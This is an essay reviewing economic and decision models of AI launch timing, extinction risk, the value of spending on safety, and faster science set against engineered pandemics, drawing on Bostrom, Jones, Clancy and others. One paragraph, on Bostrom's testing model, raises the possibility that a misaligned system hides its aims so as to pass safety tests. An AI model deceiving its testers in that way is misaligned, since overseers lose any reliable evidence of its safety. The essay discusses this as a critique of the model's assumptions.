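The model overstates the harm of waiting because it assumes a constant death rate of 2.5%. At that rate, 200 million of today's 8 billion people would die in the first year. The paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The 2.5% rate matches the average of about 40 years that people have left, but most of their deaths will come late in that period. The best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment, so we can put 0.8% into the formula in place of 2.5%. In the example, the delay then grows from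 7.3 years to about 12.5, and the risk at launch falls from 10% to 3%. The best launch date would actually be slightly earlier, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

In the extreme case of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, success would hold their death rate where it already is, so launching this year would add no more to their expected lifespan than launching next year. As long as the risk of launching is still falling, they do better to wait until ageing begins to raise their death rate.

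### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their years. One is pure time preference, or caring less about a year only because it is further away. A discount rate ρ of 3% reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 1/(m₁ + 0.03), or about 33 years, and the ordinary 40 to about 18. If the choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%.

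Discounting replaces m₀ + r with m₀ + ρ + r in the timing formula. This has little effect when safety improves quickly but a large one when progress is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the recommendation changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the recommended wait is 142 years, by which time almost no one whose interests were counted would still be alive.

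The second feature is quality. If life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, people lose more by waiting for it. The third is that extra years may be worth less the more of them one has. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which a total of *x* QALYs has the value:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

His main value of γ is 0.26, so value grows as x^0.74. Doubling someone's remaining life multiplies its value by only 1.67, so they would turn down a coin flip between double their remaining years and instant death. The 0.26 comes from health economics studies, which typically put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85.

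Applying these changes to the example, with a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year, gives:

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| 3%, and life becomes twice as good | 72% | 5.6 years | 14% |
| 3%, and life becomes ten times as good | 94% | 4.4 years | 19% |
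| 3%, and life becomes better without limit | 100% | 4.2 years | 20% |
| 3%, twice as good, γ = 0.26 | 61% | 6.5 years | 12% |

Making life ten times as good shortens the delay, but going from there to infinitely good shortens it by only a few more months. Once the better life is good enough, the years before it hardly count, and the best choice is the one that maximises the chance of reaching it. Launching too early and dying while waiting both lower that chance. Even if the better life were infinitely good, the risk at launch should be no higher than (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), which is 20% here.

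A better quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. If the risk starts at 50%, falls by 10% a year, and quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If the technology instead makes life twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

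### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research will probably progress unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. After that, he expects diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the following year, 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists and launch with a risk of about 15%. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for about four years and launch with a risk of about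 20%. Bostrom calls this pattern "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

The slogan depends on the burst, and the rates behind it are assumptions. The faster route ends with a higher risk than the slower one, but it is still better because the launch comes more than two years sooner.

A pause does less harm if fewer people die during it, so the best pause is longer. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, perhaps through anti-ageing drugs. If the system already exists and carries an 80% risk, the best pause then grows from 6.3 years to 18, or to about 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If near-superintelligent AI instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause would shrink to 2.6 years.

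One reader objected that these cases are only a side check, and that if longevity medicine could change the answer this much, the paper should estimate how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's brains after death, would justify a slower schedule, but noted that technical progress has been slow and few people choose preservation. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which is another reason to pause late. The reader's point still seems right, since the main results give no weight to a possibility that Bostrom considers important.

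With testing, developers can launch when the evidence of safety is good enough instead of on a fixed date. In Bostrom's testing model, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. A system with risk *r* fails a test with probability *r*. The average risk before any test is 50%. An immediate test would lower the average to about 20% if the system passed and raise it to about 80% if it failed.

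Testing raises expected value in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly increases the risk. In another, it delays the launch by about a year and lowers the risk from 23% to 21%. Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

The model also assumes that a dangerous system will not deceive its testers. If deception lets dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, passing is not evidence of safety. The mathematician Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims, and cites growing evidence that present systems are beginning to show such awareness.

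### People who cannot wait

The best date differs from person to person. With a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year, the best wait under the timing formula is 2.2 years for someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying and about 11 years for someone with a 1% chance. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain than those who are comfortable.

Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

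The old are worse off if we count the years they have left, but better off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom tests the second measure with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the younger one has the stronger claim just for having lived less, and prefers to compare total lifespans, which are equal here.

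Another view is that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. The old would then gain less from superintelligence, while the young could lose most of a normal life, so the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people who see little value in later years may be reacting to the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

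His argument from priority seems weaker than he suggests, because he mostly judges who is badly off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If we judge by how people actually end up, a child killed by a failed launch is among the worst off, so preventing that death should get extra weight too.

### Whether the 1,400 years decide the answer

Several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 was arbitrary and settled the result in advance. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high. He also pointed out that in his fuller models, even lifespans of a billion years would not make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

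The formula supports him on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, and every year of life counts equally, the best delay is 8.2 years for a lifespan of 200 years, 7.3 for 1,400 and 7.2 for a million. It rises to about 12 only if success brings no more than 60 years. So as long as success extends life by a lot, the exact lifespan has little effect on the best delay.

The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only 1% of people did and the rest kept their ordinary 40 years, the average would be 53.6 years and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 25%. If only 3,000 billionaires benefited, as one commenter imagined, the average would rise by about four and a half hours and the break-even risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's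 scope.

### What people want besides more years

In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that QALYs don't measure. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think us crazy for asking.

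Bostrom replied that the effects of concern for others might roughly cancel, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. He said most technology is already a black box to people, and he thought AI could help them understand the world. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk that he had set aside and might never write. He would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but he thought it might deserve some weight alongside other views.

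The wish to protect future generations could change the answer a great deal. One reader asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. With a 50% risk that falls by 20% a year, the same sacrifice would allow a delay of about 15 years instead of 7.3 and cut the risk at launch from 10% to under 2%. People would still expect to live more than 950 years. Because life expectancy changes little when the launch date is near the optimum, even a modest concern for humanity's survival would justify waiting for a much safer launch.

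### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, however good the odds. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström refuses, and thinks any sane person would do the same.

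The jump is also too risky by Bostrom's arithmetic. For people with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies a risk of death of at most about 1 in 4 million. The taxi example is therefore a poor counterexample to the calculation, but it does show that the driver has to ask before taking such a risk.

Häggström finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit complained that the models put a utilitarian planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answered that patients also need someone to work out the trade-offs before they choose, and that one can analyse the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. Bostrom also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are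 neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate.

That answers the charge that the calculation itself ignores consent, but the surgery analogy is still incomplete. A patient can accept a risk for themselves, whereas a launch would expose billions of people who might refuse. A majority vote doesn't fully solve this, since the minority would face the same risk of death. But under a ban, people who would have accepted the gamble would die of old age. Most of us think it is worse to expose people to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, and the models give that difference no weight.

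### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

Bostrom adds in a footnote that we could interpret the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the probability that everyone does. He suggests that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence might then be even higher than 97%, because some people might survive it.

A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 expected without the launch. Almost everyone would call this launch an atrocity. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should find a 97% chance of killing everyone worse still, because in the first case the surviving 3% could rebuild.

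Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to say the model makes a 97% risk "acceptable". The model ignores how benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery would leave people with very unequal lives even though their chances were equal.

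These replies show that he doesn't endorse the massacre, but his fuller models don't rule it out. With γ = 0.26 and no discounting, the break-even figure is still about 93%. With the 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life, it is 61%, so killing 60% of people to benefit the other 40% would still count as a gain. A moral limit on killing some people to benefit others would rule it out, but a sum of life years doesn't contain one. Anyone who accepts such a limit has to decide whether it also covers gambles with everyone's lives.

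### Whether the paper recommends anything

Bostrom writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste while disowning the advice, and he dreads policymakers taking that case literally.

The complaint has some merit. Bostrom presents surgery as the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only if we ignore future people. In one version of the paper, he calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, though in the version he posted for discussion he calls this only "plausible". But philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, and many people defend faster AI development by arguing that it would save lives now.

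The paper also lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret military projects or less cooperative states, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing power might accumulate during it and make the eventual transition more abrupt. Bostrom says much less about the possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research.

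He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates that leads are now a few months, so the 7.3-year wait in the example would need an agreement among competitors or governments. He thinks pauses of that kind are the most likely to go wrong.

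## How richer consumption changes the risk worth taking

In his models, Bostrom mostly weighs the risk of extinction against extra years of life. A technology could also make people much richer, but extra money becomes less valuable the more of it people have. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk greater wealth alone would justify. He imagines an AI that might kill everyone but also raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years.

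### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's first model, society decides how many years to run the AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and growth stops when the AI is switched off.

We need to put lives and consumption on one scale. The $10 million that the US government will spend to prevent one expected death comes to $250,000 a year for a typical 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption in Jones's figures is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Call this multiple *v*. Running the AI for one more year gains 10% of consumption and costs 1% × *v*, so it is worth doing as long as:

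0.01 × v < 0.10

At *v* = 6, the cost is 6% of consumption, and the AI should run. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. They should switch the AI off when *v* reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here.

How long that takes depends on how quickly money loses its value. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, as it does if utility is logarithmic. With today's consumption *c* set to 1, this gives:

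v = 6 + ln c

*v* reaches 10 when ln c = 4, at which point people are 55 times as rich as today. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so a one-in-three risk of extinction is acceptable in the model. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the AI raises consumption by only 10%, so it should never run. Jones made up both risk figures, and nobody knows enough to choose between them.

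### When extra money soon stops mattering

For faster diminishing returns, Jones uses the formula that Bostrom applied to years of life, with consumption in place of years and a constant ū added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case), cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2, and cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3. Bostrom's γ was only 0.26, because extra years of life lose their value much more slowly than extra dollars. The constant ū makes the value of life higher than that of death, which is set at 0. Jones chooses ū so that *v* is 6 today.

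With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7. The value of a year of life is now v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1% are:

| γ | Consumption at which to stop (today = 1) | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
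| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under the same formula, the risk a person would accept depends on how much they consume. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of only 2.5. That person would accept even the 2% yearly risk for about five years, while the average American would refuse it from the start. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to take this kind of risk, but the decision to run the AI would apply to both.

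### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

In Jones's second model, the choice is between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, so they live 100 years on average. The model counts everyone alive in each future year and discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births.

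If γ is 2, each future year is worth at most 7, minus whatever people lose by not being infinitely rich. With the death rate added to the discount rate, the totals per person now alive are:

- Without the AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325
- With the AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. The next table gives all of Jones's break-even risks, including those for a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

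| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In a July 2025 talk about the published version of the paper, Jones put the break-even risk at 2% or less for both γ = 2 and γ = 3. The 2023 figures above support that only for γ = 3.

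Infinite consumption adds so little when γ = 2 because utility has a ceiling. It raises the total from 325 to 350, and 10% growth already provides two-thirds of that gain. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and people should accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and it seems like a reason to distrust log utility (γ = 1) at extreme wealth.

The ceiling is questionable too, since new products might keep raising it. The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out that an infinitely rich person could live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy. The results also differ for values of γ between Jones's cases. At γ = 1.5, his formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption.

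Halving the death rate matters far more than growth when γ is 2 or 3. If we ignore consumption, the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years at the old death rate and 1/0.015 = 66.7 years at the new one, so a 25% extinction risk breaks even. Lower mortality directly offsets extinction risk because dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss in this model. Extra years also don't become less valuable as people get richer.

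Caring more about the distant future lowers the risk worth taking if the AI brings only wealth, but can raise it if the AI also lengthens lives. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gets the longer lives.

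The 91% comes largely from letting the population grow faster forever, which no civilisation with limited resources could do. Jones avoids this problem in a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Maximising an undiscounted sum then justifies a risk of up to 50%. This still assumes that people who refuse the AI would never get longer lives some other way. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within a few centuries, refusing the AI would only delay that gain, while extinction would also prevent all the lives that came after.

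### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

In Jones's first model, living standards do not grow unless the AI is running. Tom Houlden's forum post, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth while the AI runs and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk accepted falls from about 31% to 14%. With γ at 2 or 3, the AI should not run at all. Ordinary growth matters less if AI would raise growth to 30%.

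Houlden also considers pausing for safety research. In these cases the AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause also means people get rich later, so it helps only if returns to consumption diminish slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a gain of 3.27% to a loss of roughly 0.4%.

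If people can choose the length of the pause, and the risk falls by 10% for each year they wait, the best pause in some cases is 5 or 13 years, which lowers the yearly risk to about 0.6% or 0.27% respectively. The original post found no worthwhile pause in many other cases, but an August 2025 correction fixed a coding error and showed that a pause was worthwhile in some of them. So ordinary growth clearly weakens the case for accepting the risk, but the case for a pause depends on how much it reduces the risk.

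### What avoiding the risk is worth

Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life because it is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove their own 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they spend $10 million and prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to extinction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP a year, excluding any value for people not yet born.

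He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount. The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth, so how much to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. People value a remaining life at 180 years of average consumption. The best spending then comes out at 15.8% of GDP a year, and other assumptions change it as follows:

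| Assumption changed | Best spending per year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with initial risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other inputs. On average, the best level of spending to reduce the risk was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was best in about 65% of simulations, and spending nothing was best in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026).

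These spending figures seem far too high for the inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The recommended plan costs about $134,000 per person over ten years and removes a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000. The formula, which the simulations also use, appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. If we count all ten years of lost consumption, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

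The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on that formula, and we can use it to test a particular budget. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.085 percentage points of risk, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Early safety research might well do that if people take the cheapest precautions first. But somebody has to make the case that it would, and Jones's inputs are guesses.

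Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest much more, but doubts that ordinary values of life predict what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She looks at asteroid defence. By her generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion and lowered the chance of a collision fatal to its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million Americans, this implies:

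$3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

The $0.75 million figure is a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as Jones's benchmark. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may struggle to judge small probabilities. Countries can also leave the spending to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. This suggests that governments may spend too little even when voters support the cause. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. None of this shows that $0.75 million is the right value.

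### The price of a year of life

A donor who could help people anywhere needs a different comparison. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimates what it costs to save a year of life by preventing extinction, counting only people who already exist. He starts with 7.6 billion people who have 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion years of life in total. He puts the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, or 0.01% a year, and assumes that $1 billion would reduce one year's risk by a hundredth. A simple multiplication gives:

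0.0001 × 0.01 × 247 billion = 247,000 years of life, at about $4,000 each

Lewis's full model uses ranges instead of single numbers. It gives an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. But its expected benefit of 330,000 years per $1 billion implies a cost of only about $3,000 per year. The average is higher because a few very expensive cases pull it up. Someone who wants to save the most expected years with a fixed budget should use the lower figure.

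Both figures are well below the $250,000 that Jones assigns to a year of American life, and Lewis notes that $9,200 compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. For a donor, though, both are far above Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for good global health charities.

That comparison depends heavily on how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader assumed that AI poses a 10% risk over 50 years and that $1 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth. This is a thousand times the reduction Lewis assumes, and it lowers the cost per life saved from roughly $100,000 or more to $125. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* also estimates that reducing existential risk costs $125 to $1,250 per present life saved, compared with $4,500 for bed nets and similar programmes. Nobody has measured these effects, so the estimates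 depend mostly on how optimistic their makers are about prevention.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

The danger of extinction also affects how much people should care about the future. A benefit due in 50 years is worth less if there may be nobody left to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate this danger from the ordinary risk of dying. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of death and M the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Someone who cares only about their own consumption multiplies its value by this factor for each year of delay:

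(1 − M) × (1 − m)

Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore *m* if births replace deaths, because a member of the family will still be there to benefit. The factor is then 1 − M, since having children doesn't protect a family against the end of humanity.

With *m* at 1%, a benefit in 50 years is worth the following share of the same benefit today:

| Yearly extinction risk | Cares only about themselves | Cares equally about descendants |
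|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58% | 95% |
| 1% | 37% | 61% |

The higher extinction risk cuts both values by about 36%. Growiec and Prettner argue that when people learn extinction is more likely, they become more impatient and so less willing to pay for long-term projects, including those that would prevent extinction. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no evidence that people who hear warnings about extinction save or plan less.

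They make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk, which covers most of the cases that matter here. In Jones's model, where the danger comes only once, doubling the initial risk *raises* the best amount to spend on safety, because there is more to gain by removing the risk. The paradox is more convincing when the danger returns every year, as in Thorstad's model, because the same proportional cut then adds less to the future when the risk is higher. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner themselves find that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies enormous spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology.

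## Faster science set against engineered pandemics

The same kind of calculation works for technologies other than AI, and the most detailed example comes from biology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a philanthropist who speeds up science does good on balance. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward the day when small groups can release engineered viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period after that day the "time of perils", borrowing Sagan's phrase but applying it only to biological dangers.

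### A year without science

Clancy begins with a parent who can pause science for one year and so delay the perils by a year. During the perils, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying each year. The parent's child will be born just as they begin, and will later have a child too. If each life contains welfare U, an extra year of danger costs 2dU, because a child who dies never has the grandchild. Only the grandchild benefits from the extra year of science, since discoveries take decades to reach most people. Let *x* be the grandchild's proportional gain from higher income and *y* the gain from a longer life. Science should continue if:

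2dU < (x + y)U, which gives d < (x + y)/2

He assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, and a healthy year today is worth 2 units, so *x* is 0.0025/2, or 0.125%. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year each year. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which makes *y* about 0.26%. The break-even *d* is then roughly 0.2% a year. Jones's higher value of life (six years' consumption instead of two) would lower it only to about 0.15%.

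The full model covers everyone and compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. Its main assumptions are:

- The perils begin in 15 years, but the benefits of today's science arrive in 74. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a pandemic would cross borders within weeks.
- The pause eventually cuts one year's technological growth from 1% to 0.75%, and costs a little over half of one year's progress in health.
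- Each year there is a 2% chance that AI, a nuclear war or something else changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The basic model ignores any effect of the pause after that, so the 2% works like a discount rate.

Clancy compares the average dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In a simple version of the model, where the pause permanently slows population growth, the science dollar does 331 times as much good if there are no perils. In a more realistic version, where births stay constant and health gains shrink over time, the figure is 69. He prefers the second version, partly because the first counts people who are never born as equal to people who die early.

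The two versions give much closer figures for how much danger would cancel the benefits. The break-even point is 0.15% added mortality a year in the first and 0.13% in the second, or between 10 and 13 million deaths a year at today's population. *The Economist* estimated about 10 million excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2021. If civilisation is not at stake, engineered pandemics would have to kill slightly more people in an average year than Covid-19 did in 2021 before pausing science did more good than harm.

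### The forecasting tournament

Clancy uses the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, to estimate how likely such deaths are. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the tournament included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) and 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed and revised their forecasts in separate groups, and did the same again in mixed groups. Finally, they saw what other groups had concluded and could revise once more. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For some long-run questions, they rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

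*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of this moved neither side much. The first two rows below give the groups' median forecasts for engineered pathogens, and the last two give the yearly figures that Clancy derives from them.

| | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill over 1% of people within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
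| Cause extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Added yearly mortality during the perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 18 |
| Yearly extinction risk during the perils | 0.00016% | 0.02286% | 143 |

The extinction figures are easier to derive. The experts' answers imply a 30% chance that AI or some other catastrophe will transform or end civilisation before 2100. Clancy wants the risk in a world where that doesn't happen, so he divides the experts' 1% extinction risk by 0.7 to get 1.43%. That is about 0.023% a year over the 63 years from 2037, when he thinks their forecasts put the start of the perils. The superforecasters put the chance of a transformation or other extinction below 4%, so their figure hardly changes.

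To estimate mortality, he assumes that pandemics that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity kill 2% on average, and that larger ones that leave survivors kill an average of 20%. On these assumptions, more than half of the experts' mortality figure of 0.0385% comes from the chance that everyone dies. Excluding extinction would shrink the 18-fold gap in mortality to about eightfold.

That makes the extinction forecasts very important, but they rest on little evidence. The organisers asked those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament. They kept them out of the group discussions because a written debate might have spread dangerous ideas. Williams reports that only seven biological risk experts completed the second survey. The organisers had recruited partly from groups that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than their profession as a whole.

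If we count only deaths, the disagreement between superforecasters and experts doesn't matter much in Clancy's model. The return to science in the realistic version falls from 69 to 68 using the superforecasters' estimate and to 48 using the experts'. Both estimates are far below the break-even level.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 2% annual chance of upheaval. At that rate, present trends have a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive, but at 5% a year they have only a 2% chance. Using 5% in the simple version of the model lowers the break-even from 0.15% to about 0.014%, which is below the experts' forecast. The 0.15% figure is therefore unreliable for anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a decade or two. However, the model may underestimate the value of science, because it doesn't count any value that discoveries keep after the upheaval,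 or benefits that reach people in rich countries long before the 74 years are up.

### Adding extinction

Extinction would also prevent whatever comes after the present era. Let V\* be the total welfare humanity can expect once AI or something else has changed the world, *p* the chance that the present era lasts another year (98%), and dₓ the yearly risk of extinction. In an appendix, Clancy writes the value of the future during the perils as:

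V = this year's welfare + p(1 − dₓ) × next year's V + (1 − p) × V\*

The remaining possibility, with probability p × dₓ, is that humanity dies out and gets nothing more. He expands next year's V in the same way, over and over, and then compares the result with a world in which a pause removes one year of the risk. The net value of a year of science is:

gains in income and health, minus added deaths − dₓ × (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − dₓ)) × V\*

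The fraction is the chance that humanity would otherwise have survived until the new era. It is about 99% on the experts' forecast and almost 100% on the superforecasters', so the extra loss is close to dₓ × V\*.

We can find the break-even by measuring everything in years of the present world's welfare, meaning 8 billion people living as they do today. On the experts' forecast, the income and health benefits of a year of science, minus the added deaths, come to only about eight days of that welfare in the realistic version. The benefits are small because they arrive late, if at all. Dividing eight days by a risk of 0.023% gives a break-even of about 95 years. If V\* is more than that, the year of science does more harm than good.

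| Forecast | Realistic version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (1 in 4,400 a year) | 95 years | 472 years |
| Superforecasters (1 in 625,000 a year) | 18,967 years | 90,964 years |

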